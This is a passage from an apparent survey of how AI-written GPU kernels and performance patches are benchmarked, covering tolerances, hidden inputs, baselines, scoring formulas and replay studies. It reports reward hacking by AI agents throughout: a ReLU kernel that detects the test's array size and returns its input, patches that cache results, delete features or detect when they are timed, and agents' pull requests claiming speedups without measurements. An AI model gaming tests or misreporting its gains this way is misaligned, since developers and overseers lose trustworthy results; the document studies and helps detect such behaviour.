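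Lower precision is sometimes a sensible optimisation, and Lin and colleagues allow it if the outputs meet a tight tolerance. For most problems, they set the tolerance by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the error they observe.

A tolerance that is too tight rejects correct kernels, since adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding (see "Checking that the new program gives the same outputs"). Zhang and colleagues estimate that legitimate errors on KernelBench can reach about 0.0006, so they use a tolerance of 0.001. Tightening it to 0.0001 lowers the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solves from 99% to 83%, but raises its average speedup from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rises because it includes only solved problems, and the stricter test mostly removes slow kernels that add up many numbers.

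### Inputs that are too narrow

Standard KernelBench testing fills arrays with random numbers between 0 and 1. One problem is to implement ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, so on these arrays the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the array had the benchmark's dimensions and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed the tests with a measured speedup of 374x. For arrays of any other size it ran a proper ReLU kernel, so testing more sizes would not have exposed the fault.

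KernelBench-Verified keeps the sizes and changes the numbers. A kernel has to pass on all four versions of the inputs:

| Inputs | Faults they are meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Original | Basic errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and rounding errors with larger numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Errors close to zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that assume positive numbers |

The negative inputs caught the most failures, including the ReLU kernel. The other two exposed mistakes that look more like ordinary bugs. One kernel rescaled numbers using their variance, which it calculated as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. That formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it inaccurate when the two terms are large and nearly equal. If the values average 10,000 with a variance of 1, the mean of the squares is 100,000,001. A 32-bit floating-point number rounds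 this to 100,000,000, so the calculated variance is 0. The kernel passed the test with the original inputs, but its largest error was 0.236 when they were tripled.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had already found that KernelBench overstated the rate of correct kernels by 31%, a figure that Zhang and colleagues say applies to the single-operation problems. The researchers used o3-mini to write extra tests and checked them by hand. One kernel that KernelBench had accepted read memory outside its data when it used more threads than a row had elements. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) surveyed five kernel benchmarks and optimisation systems and found that none varied input size or number format when checking correctness.

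Researchers disagree about whether to vary the input size. Zhang and colleagues keep it fixed because kernels written for one size can be much faster. One of their kernels specified exactly 64 channels, which let the compiler unroll a loop completely, and it achieved a speedup of 2.2. SOL-ExecBench instead tests most problems on about 16 sets of dimensions. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) plan 20 public and 80 hidden cases per operation for *CANN Bench*, a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips. A fixed size is reasonable if the kernel's owner will only use that size, but a library needs kernels that work for all the sizes its users may supply.

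*Measuring the Checker* (2026) used 8,215 planted faults in 235 problems to compare correctness checks. KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more of them than the official check did. Its four sets of inputs accounted for 4.0 points and its change in tolerance for 4.5. The two papers differ on whether this tolerance is tighter or looser than the official one, perhaps because they refer to different versions of KernelBench. Changing only the input values cannot reveal some faults that appear when an array does not divide evenly into blocks. A set of two inputs, the official one and another chosen for each problem, caught more faults than KernelBench-Verified's four. A method that used much more extreme values also caught more, but it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

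Some wrong kernels passed all four versions. Zhang and colleagues took 453 kernels that had passed and were faster than PyTorch, and asked two language models to look for cheating. Both flagged the same six. The researchers read the code and judged four to be real exploits and two to be legitimate. One exploit multiplied a table of predictions by the wrong labels and then averaged about a billion results. Because the predictions and labels were random, the average was almost the same as the correct one.

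Another of the four kernels is less clearly wrong. It calculates a running product and stops once the product is exactly zero, which is correct for all finite inputs. However, its speedup of 4.3 does not generalise, because the product reaches zero quickly only when most of the inputs are small. Four is probably too low a count of the wrong kernels, since one of the judges alone flagged eight more with incorrect algebra whose errors were within the tolerance.

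In three other KernelBench problems, the operations cancel out, so the correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 could return zeros directly without cheating, and it recorded speedups of 71, 34 and 235. The outputs and times were correct, but a faster way to produce zeros has no practical use. Zhang and colleagues excluded these problems. Including them would have raised GPT-5.5's average speedup on chains of operations from 0.85 to about 0.98.

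### The choice of baseline

Modern NVIDIA GPUs contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices very quickly. PyTorch can use them for 32-bit data in a mode called TF32, which drops some of each number's digits. TF32 makes some matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, with little loss of accuracy for neural networks, and a programmer can switch it on with one line of code. It is off in KernelBench's standard baseline, so a candidate that only switches it on appears to be a large improvement.

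Zhang and colleagues switched TF32 on for the baseline and tested seven models in May 2026. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted. GPT-5.5 did best, but its average speedup over all problems (a geometric mean) fell from 1.43 under standard scoring to 0.88 with the new baseline and the hidden tests. No model reached 1 on any of the three groups of problems. The two corrections had different effects on GPT-5.5's results:

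| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Single operations | Chains of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Effect of the hidden tests | −15% | −3% |
| Effect of the TF32 baseline | −23% | −47% |
| With both corrections | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Most of the drop therefore came from the baseline, particularly for chains, where matrix multiplication often takes most of the time. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations such as ReLU, where a shortcut is easy to write and TF32 often makes no difference. The baseline also affected more problems. It alone substantially changed at least one model's result on 53 of the 250 problems, the hidden tests alone did so on 29, and both did on six.

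The new baseline may be too harsh on kernels that leave matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library. The paper acknowledges that substituting a new baseline time penalises them. If these kernels still did the multiplication in the slower mode, a user who switched on TF32 for the whole program would see better results than the paper reports. The result for one chain of operations suggests that they did. The candidate took almost five times as long as the baseline, even though it had changed only steps that took 0.15 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds.

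In another respect, the baseline is easy to beat, because Zhang and colleagues did not use `torch.compile`, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, which can fuse operations without a language model. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference `torch.compile` makes. For chains of operations, the table shows the share of kernels that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

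| Model | Against ordinary PyTorch | Against `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 25.6% | 1.9% |

`torch.compile` is sometimes a weaker baseline than ordinary PyTorch. CUDA-L1's median speedup was 1.72 against compiled PyTorch and 1.42 against ordinary PyTorch, which suggests that compilation slowed many of the reference programs. The fairest baseline for each problem is the fastest standard setting, since a user can try them all without writing a kernel.

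Faster kernels may also need more memory, which a speed reward doesn't measure. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more peak memory than PyTorch. Its kernels saved memory on 82% of the single operations but only 36% of the complete networks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to avoid a step that already took almost no time. Peak memory rose by 81%, and the program ran at about a quarter of the baseline's speed.

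### Measuring against the hardware

SOL-ExecBench avoids relying on a software baseline alone by estimating the shortest time the hardware would allow:

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes to move}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

The GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the limit. If $T_b$ is the baseline's time and $T_k$ the candidate's, the score is

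$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{limit}})}.$$

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. If the baseline is 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

Speedup alone is a poor indicator of how much room for improvement is left. Across the agents' kernels, the correlation between speedup over PyTorch and distance from the hardware limit was only 0.10. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the hardware limit, which can happen when the PyTorch version is very inefficient.

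The limit also helps to detect false gains, because a kernel that appears to run faster than the limit allows should be inspected. The ReLU array in KernelBench takes up 6.4 gigabytes. The GPU that Zhang and colleagues used moves 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading the array and writing the result takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that does this work could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second. The check can raise false alarms, because the estimate uses only the sizes of the arrays and leaves out legitimate savings that depend on their contents. It also misses false gains when the measured time is above the limit.

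### Checks during training

Researchers can discard a bad benchmark result afterwards, but training reinforces it before anyone checks it. *Kevin* rewarded each correct kernel with 0.3 plus its speedup. Early versions of the model learned to copy the PyTorch program, which earned about 1.3 without making it faster, or to write a faulty kernel with the PyTorch version as a fallback. The researchers then gave zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations. This rule also excludes some good programs, since leaving a matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library is often the best choice.

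Liu and colleagues trained models to write kernels in Triton, a language similar to Python. Some answers contained a kernel that the program never called. A search of the text would still find that kernel, so the training environment records which kernels run and marks an answer as incorrect if none do. In the tests on chains of operations, the share of such answers fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. Without the check, the models stopped improving after about 50 training steps.

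*KernelGenBench* (2026) also reruns the program with the generated kernel disabled. If the output stays the same, the kernel contributed nothing to it.

A kernel can run and still be nearly useless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model replaced a small addition that took 0.014% of the GPU's time and left everything else to PyTorch. In a better answer to another problem, the generated kernels accounted for 86% of the time. The researchers added this share to the reward, so that a correct answer earned

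$$R = 1 + \min(\text{speedup},\,3) + \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}},$$

where $T_{\text{generated}}$ is the time spent in the model's own kernels and $T_{\text{total}}$ is the GPU time for the whole program. During training they also discarded most answers in which this share was low. Together, the two changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2.

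The new term normally does not reward a slow kernel, because the speedup falls by more than the share rises, but it can when the speedup is above the cap. Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the candidate leaves 1 millisecond of work to PyTorch. If its own kernel takes 1 millisecond, the speedup is 5, which counts as 3, and the reward is 4.5. If its kernel takes 2 milliseconds, the speedup is 3.3, which still counts as 3, and the reward rises to 4.67. Liu and colleagues report that speedups above 3 are uncommon, so this may rarely matter for now.

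The cap is there to stop a single faulty timing from dominating training. Li and colleagues also limited unusually large rewards in CUDA-L1. To time each kernel accurately, they gave it a GPU to itself for 30 minutes, ran it alternately with the reference in random order, and repeated the measurement on a second GPU if the speedup was above 3. A second model inspected the code after any sudden jump in reward, using a growing collection of known exploits. "Detecting false gains, and what they teach a model" covers what happens when false gains accumulate over many training steps.

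### Gains that held up

With the TF32 baseline and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5 still produced a correct kernel that beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. A user could keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest, so the model can be useful even with an average speedup below 1. The GELU kernel passed on all four sets of inputs, and its speedup does not depend on the choice of baseline because GELU involves no matrix multiplication.

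Zhang and colleagues also ran every problem in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, so the reference and the candidate worked at the same precision. GPT-5.5's average speedup was 1.63 on chains of operations and 1.12 on complete networks, but still 0.90 on single operations. When multiplication is faster, memory traffic takes up a larger share of the total time, so fusion saves proportionally more. These averages cover only correct kernels, and GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems in BF16 (84.5% of the chains, compared with 99%).

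The figure of 0.88 also comes from models that had to write each kernel in one attempt, without running and revising it. *Kevin* tested its trained model both ways, with 128 kernels per problem. The best kernel's speedup averaged 0.65 when all 128 were separate first attempts, and 1.10 when the model wrote 16 series of eight, using test results to revise each kernel in turn. On one problem, the first version had a speedup of 1.06, the third was slower than PyTorch at 0.61, and the seventh reached 1.93. These speedups are measured against ordinary PyTorch, so they are not directly comparable with 0.88.

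The agents in SOL-ExecBench also worked over several rounds. After the researchers removed the rejected submissions, the median score was 0.732 with PyTorch's time as the baseline, so a typical solution closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the hardware limit. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a more recent agent system, tests each run's new best kernel on extreme values and sizes outside the benchmark.

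CUDA-L1's corrected results still show a gain, but the typical speedup is much smaller than the mean. Li and colleagues report a mean speedup of 3.12 over ordinary PyTorch and a median of 1.42. The mean is higher because a few kernels have speedups of up to 120. One problem multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix and does a full multiplication. CUDA-L1's version multiplies each row by one number and runs 64 times as fast. The gain is real, but it depends on the reference using a method that an experienced programmer would have avoided.

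Gains are much smaller when a kernel has to work inside a complete system. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) took 31 tasks from changes developers had made to PyTorch and other widely used AI software. It put each generated kernel into the original software, then tested the kernel, the accuracy of the AI models that used it, and the speed of the whole system. On average, the language models completed only 18.71% of the tasks, and the overall speedup was about 1, meaning almost no gain.

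Part of the reason is that one kernel usually accounts for only some of the running time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) investigates this limit. If an operation takes 2% of a model's running time, making it 8.5 times as fast speeds up the whole model by 1.8%.

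## Speeding up whole software projects

The same limit applies to ordinary software, so in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines, somebody first has to find the code that uses most of the running time. Researchers give this job to agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and revise their work over many steps. An agent receives a repository, which holds all of a project's code, and usually a script that runs slowly. It must then write a patch (a set of edits to the code) that makes the script faster without breaking anything else.

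Most of a repository's existing tests check correctness and have to finish quickly, so they may barely run the slow code. Some also reject valid alternatives because developers wrote them to check one specific change, as OpenAI points out in a review of coding benchmarks. A repository also doesn't show how much faster its code could be, so a twofold speedup could be the best possible result or far short of an achievable hundredfold one. Benchmark designers therefore find a past change in which an expert made the code faster, give the agent the version from just before it, and use the expert's speedup as the target.

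### Benchmarks built from experts' patches

Three benchmarks follow this plan with different workloads, tests and scores:

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 from 10 projects | 140 from 9 projects | 498 from 9 projects |
| Workload | Several scripts by a language model | The project's unit tests | One script by the researchers |
| Correctness gate | Checks in the same scripts | The same unit tests | The project's own tests |
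| Result for one task | Pass at 95% of the expert's speed | Reduction in running time | Agent's speedup divided by the expert's |

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a language model in *GSO* to find past code changes that looked like optimisations and to write test scripts for them. They kept a change if it made several scripts significantly faster, then reviewed the tasks by hand. About 60% of the tasks involve languages other than Python, such as C. The agent sees one script, and the harness also scores its patch on hidden ones.

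GSO combines the results using the harmonic mean, which is the number of scripts divided by the sum of 1/speedup. If a patch runs one script 1,000 times as fast as the expert's version and another at a tenth of its speed, the geometric mean is 10 but the harmonic mean is 0.2, so the patch fails.

SWE-Perf's instructions name the functions to optimise, so the agent has less to find. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, give the agent only the repository and a slow script. They chose their tasks in four steps:

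1. They searched for pull requests (proposed changes) with words such as "speedup", and dropped any that altered the tests, which could mean new behaviour.
2. They ran each project's test suite under a coverage tool and kept a pull request only if at least one test exercised code that the expert had changed. These tests became the correctness gate.
3. They wrote a script for each task to show the expert's improvement.
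4. They timed the script with and without the expert's patch, and kept the task if the difference was more than twice the standard deviation of the timings.

Loading a Python file runs its definition lines, so a test that only loads a file appears to cover part of it. The researchers filtered those lines out in step 2 to avoid misleading coverage figures. Writing the scripts took them nearly 200 hours, according to OpenHands (2026), whose agent software the study used. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a poor substitute for the researchers, as 47% of the workloads it wrote showed no significant gain from the expert's patch.

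The tests selected by coverage are those that run the expert's changes, so an agent that edits a different function may break something that none of them checks.

### Finding the slow code

Agents often edit different functions from the ones the expert edited. Ma and colleagues divided each expert's speedup among the functions that produced it, and found that over 68% of the gains came from functions the agent never edited. Agents also tended to stop at the first measurable improvement. When they fell short of the expert, they had typically used only 30 to 50 of their 100 permitted actions.

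In one task from pandas, a library for data tables, the expert made the code run 20.5 times as fast by avoiding the conversion of a column to a slow general-purpose format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made it run 2.3 times as fast by adding a shortcut for columns with no missing values.

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) traces many such failures to poor use of profilers, which record where a program spends its time. Agents often skip profiling or use Python's built-in profiler, which cannot show where time goes inside code written in C. In one GSO task, which replaces text in an array, the program spent 80% of its time creating small objects in C.

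PerfAgent gives the agent a short summary from a profiler that covers both Python and C. After each submission, it rebuilds the project, runs the tests affected by the agent's changes, profiles the result and asks for further improvement. It allows up to five submissions and keeps the fastest correct one. On the text task, the first two versions added shortcuts in Python, the third moved the work into C, and the fourth reached a speedup of 5.87. Choosing tests by the agent's changes also helps check code that only the agent changed, which tests chosen by the expert's changes can miss.

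With GPT-5.1, PerfAgent matched the expert on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% for the OpenHands agent. On 100 tasks from SWE-fficiency, the share rose from 26% to 74%. SWE-fficiency times a patch only on the script that the agent has already seen, so some of this larger rise may be specific to that script.

### Replaying the experts' patches

An expert's patch is a useful target only if it is reliably faster than the original code. In July 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* by rerunning all 740 expert patches from the three benchmarks. They ran each patch 12 times, three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, using Intel and AMD processors that Google Cloud introduced between 2019 and 2025.

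| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Gave a usable result in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Patch faster than the original in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation between replays | 3.81 points | 1.41 points | 2.41 points |

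The count for GSO drops from 91 to 39 because the rule is strict. Each selected test must normally keep a speedup of at least 1.2 in all 12 replays, so one test falling below that in one replay disqualifies a patch even if it is still faster overall. Some of the excluded tasks are probably still usable.

SWE-Perf's timings varied less than those of GSO and SWE-fficiency, but its effects were so small that the variation was about 43 times the size of the median effect. The ratio was 0.07 for GSO and 0.04 for SWE-fficiency. In 101 of SWE-Perf's 138 usable tasks, the median change was within five percentage points of zero, where even a small timing error can make a gain look like a loss.

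The likely cause is the use of unit tests as workloads. If a patch makes a function twice as fast but the test spends only 0.06% of its time there, the test's running time falls by 0.03%. Quieter machines (see "Measuring execution time") would help little with an effect that small, but a workload that uses the function heavily would show the improvement. The comparison makes SWE-Perf look somewhat worse than it is, because SWE-Perf reports the smallest gain that a statistical test supports, while the other two benchmarks report plain speedups.

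### How ten tasks can decide a ranking

Chen and colleagues also examined the official leaderboards of GSO and SWE-fficiency as they stood on 30 April 2026. SWE-Perf had no comparable public results. The table lists the eight models that appear on both leaderboards, with ranks in brackets. The "milder penalty" column is the researchers' own recalculation.

| Model | GSO, tasks passed | SWE-fficiency, official score | SWE-fficiency, milder penalty | SWE-fficiency tasks faster than the expert |
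|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% (5) | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (6) | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 228 |
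| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% (8) | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 38 |

The best model in the original GSO paper passed fewer than 5% of the tasks. On SWE-fficiency, MiniMax M3 had reached a score of 0.348 by June 2026, according to LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* (2026). Stronger models have appeared since.

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the SWE-fficiency tasks, yet its official score of 0.148 seems to put it far behind. The formula explains this. If $\text{SR}_i$ is the agent's speedup on task $i$ divided by the expert's, the score over $N$ tasks is

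$$\frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(\text{SR}_i,\,0.001)}.$$

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum. A ratio of 2 adds 0.5, so beating the expert on a task can lower the sum by at most 1. But a ratio of 0.01 adds 100, and one at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit the floor on one would score 498/1,497, or 0.33. A patch can hit the floor without slowing the code down, because a patch that fails its tests counts as no change. If the expert had made the script 1,000 times as fast, the ratio would be 0.001.

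Ma and colleagues introduced the floor to stop near-zero ratios from dominating the score, but it is too low to do so. For each of the eight models, the ten lowest ratios among the 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. One task with a ratio of 0.00134 carried 33.6% of the weight for Claude Opus 4.5, and without it the model's score would be about 0.34 instead of 0.225. Ma and colleagues use this kind of average when they write that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup on average, whereas GPT-5.2's median ratio was 1.004.

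Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, so no task could add more than 2 to the sum. Six of the eight models changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairwise comparisons reversed. A severe penalty would suit a company that installs patches without checking them, because one very slow program can waste more time than many small gains save. If the company times each patch and discards the bad ones, it only misses an improvement when a patch fails.

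The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings disagreed on 9 of the 28 pairs. Applying GSO's pass/fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results reduced this to 6, so the scoring rule accounts for some of the disagreement. GSO's rule has its own drawback, especially as a training reward, because a patch that reaches 90% of the expert's speed scores zero, the same as a patch that crashes.

The researchers also pooled ten public submissions on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had passed every replay. At least one submission matched the expert on 384 tasks, and at least one beat the original code on 449. No single agent achieved these totals, and someone would have to pick the right patch for each task. Still, the pooled results leave little room to measure further progress against these experts. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a newer benchmark that includes performance work among tasks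 that run for up to 20 hours.

### Exploits in GSO

GSO's prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces, tells agents not to over-optimise for the specific inputs in the example script. Many did so anyway. In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) introduced HackDetector, which uses a language model to look for patches that exploit the tests. It works as follows:

1. It collects the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric that separates real improvements from exploits.
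2. GPT-5 reads this material several times independently, giving a verdict and its reasons each time.
3. The majority verdict becomes the label, and the share of votes for it becomes the confidence.

On average, HackDetector labelled 30% of a model's attempts as reward hacks. Some of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed them. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, this share was as high as 30%. Some patches stored the results of earlier calls or worked well only on the kind of input in the tests, and others deleted features to run faster.

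Requiring a larger share of the expert's speedup lowered the hack rate. Shetty and Jain conclude that most exploits are crude tricks that cannot reach expert speed. However, they define the rate as a share of all attempts, so a stricter threshold cannot raise it. The share of hacks among the patches that still pass would be better evidence. A speed threshold also cannot stop an exploit that produces a very large false speedup, like the ReLU kernel that returned its input.

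The judge is a language model, so the percentages depend on its accuracy and on the rubric. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand, which reveals false alarms but not missed exploits. Voting helps only with random mistakes. If each verdict independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong about 6% of the time, but five verdicts from one model are likely to repeat the same mistakes.

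Ma and colleagues saw similar behaviour while building SWE-fficiency. Some patches detected when the harness was timing them, and others saved results from one timed run to reuse in the next. The harness now rejects both kinds. Another patch, which made a pandas operation return its input table unchanged, passed the timing workload.

### Gains on one workload

A patch that doesn't cheat can still suit only the script the agent saw. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) has 102 tasks built from experts' changes to three Python libraries. A typical task has six versions of its workload, with inputs of different sizes and types. The harness measures memory as well as time, repeats the runs in fresh containers, and counts a change only if it is at least twice the noise.

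The experts' patches detectably improved running time on 93.1% of the tasks and peak memory on 70.6%. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, working as agents, wrote patches that passed the tests on 84–94% of tasks, but detectably changed running time on only 15–18%. They almost never reduced peak memory.

On SWE-fficiency, by contrast, 86% of GPT-5.2's patches were correct and faster than the original. An important difference is that SWE-Opt's agents never see the performance tests. SWE-Opt also allows fewer steps, uses different agent software and checks more strictly for noise, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hiding the tests.

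The speedup from one of Claude's patches grew with input size, reaching about 100-fold on the largest inputs, while the saving in peak memory stayed at about 16-fold. Cases like this raised Claude's average speedup to 25-fold, higher than the experts' 15.5-fold, although Claude improved far fewer programs than they did. When GPT-5.2 had to write each patch in one attempt, only four patches had a detectable effect on running time, and on average they made the programs slower.

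### What maintainers accept, and what they get

The maintainers who decide what goes into a project also have to keep the code working afterwards. Ma and colleagues found that agents often added caches shared across a whole module, or replaced a library's functions while the program was running, whereas experts made more contained changes. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared 324 performance pull requests from agents with 83 from people and found no significant difference in typical length or complexity. The two findings are compatible, because a count of lines and branches doesn't show whether a cache can return outdated results.

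METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgements of bug fixes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for three Python projects, without saying who had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for this rate, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, while others were correct but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

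Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to comments, and METR does not treat the result as a limit on their abilities. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. By September 2026, the best model passed the tests on 97% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), so the tests now barely distinguish between the leading models.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes that six AI agents had submitted to 582 repositories by October 2025. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on, and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. A project's past merge rate for agent pull requests predicted the outcome better than any measured property of the patch. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over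 90% accepted 84%. Merged fixes were also more likely than rejected ones to replace existing code rather than add new code.

When maintainers did explain a rejection, they sometimes pointed out a problem that timing measurements would not show. One agent made a program load faster by postponing some work until the first "INIT" command. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still do the work. Another agent built a new cache for a project whose query system already had one.

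Only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark as evidence of a speedup. In the study by Peng and colleagues, 45.7% of agents' pull requests gave some justification for the claimed gain, compared with 63.6% of people's, and agents relied more on reasoning than on measurement. One agent's pull request claimed a 7,400-fold speedup without any benchmark code.

Qi and colleagues reran 30 of the merged fixes at three input sizes. Eighteen delivered a real improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or were slower. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to run in isolation, which favours small changes, so the failure rate may be lower in general. One fix replaced a simple search with a binary search, which was 9% slower on the four items in the agent's test but 4.8 times as fast on 600 items.

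The tests that came with the fixes could seldom have detected a missing speedup. In 28 cases the tests could run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed. One test, from a fix outside this sample, allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation that took 41 microseconds even before the change.

Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. The binary search failed to find an item added in descending order. A faster statistical formula gave errors of up to 13% on data far from zero, and a per-client rate limit stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active. None of the agents' tests included these inputs.

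Some faults are found only after the code is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests of all kinds from agents and reports that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests. At the time of merging, little distinguished the ones that would need a fix from the rest.

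## Detecting false gains, and what they teach a model

A false gain is a rise in the score a model is trying to increase, without a rise on a held-out measure, which the model neither sees nor trains on. If a candidate's speedup is $s_{\text{public}}$ on the visible evaluation and $s_{\text{private}}$ on the held-out one, the gain is false when

$$s_{\text{public}} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{private}} \le 1.$$

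The definition covers deliberate cheating, honest mistakes and lucky measurements. This makes false gains easy to count, but finding the cause of one takes more work.

### Kernel speedups that vanished in use

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues counted false gains this way in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a study they later included in full in *SpecBench* (2026). An agent revised a program over 100 steps, using the public score to choose which versions to develop further. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on two kinds of task:

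| | Public score | Private score | False gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 GPU kernels from KernelBench | Speedup of the kernel alone | Training speed of a neural network that uses the kernel | 73.8% |
| 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing | Score on a limited set of test cases | Score on the full hidden set | 46.8% |

The researchers counted a false gain whenever the private evaluation failed to run, so these figures do not mean that the agents cheated in three-quarters of the kernel tasks. A kernel that calculates the right outputs but not the gradients that training needs would count, even if the agent had overlooked them.

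The rule also makes no allowance for noise. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of a network's training time and becomes 1.5 times as fast. Training speeds up by 0.7%, and if the measured speedup has a random error of 1%, it will be 1 or less about a quarter of the time. Whatever the reason, though, most of these kernels were no use to somebody who wants faster training.

More steps made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the share of tasks that improved publicly exceeded the share that improved privately by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100. These figures appear in the abstract as rates of reward hacking, but the difference can understate the rate because tasks that improve only privately offset some of the false gains. For example, if 90 of 100 tasks improve publicly and 35 improve privately, the difference is 55 points. If 5 of those 35 improve only privately, 60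 of the 90 public gains are false.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the real improvements early, and that the search then increasingly selects versions that exploit the public score. Luck probably contributes too, because picking the best of many noisy scores favours versions whose scores were inflated by noise (see "Measuring execution time").

The researchers also tried self-review. They showed the model its earlier versions of the code and their scores, asked whether it was exploiting the evaluation, and added any warning to later prompts. The table gives the share of false gains, averaged over the three models.

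| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% did not, which is hard to explain, so some of these differences may be chance. Reviewing every new best score had the largest effect on both benchmarks, but in opposite directions. Self-review added no new measurements, so the model could only guess which gains would carry over.

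False gains can become less common as a system improves itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own software, keeping the versions that earned higher grades. Later agents produced false gains less often than earlier ones on 38 kernel tests that had the same public-and-private design but were not used to select versions. The researchers could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

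### Held-out tests have to differ in kind

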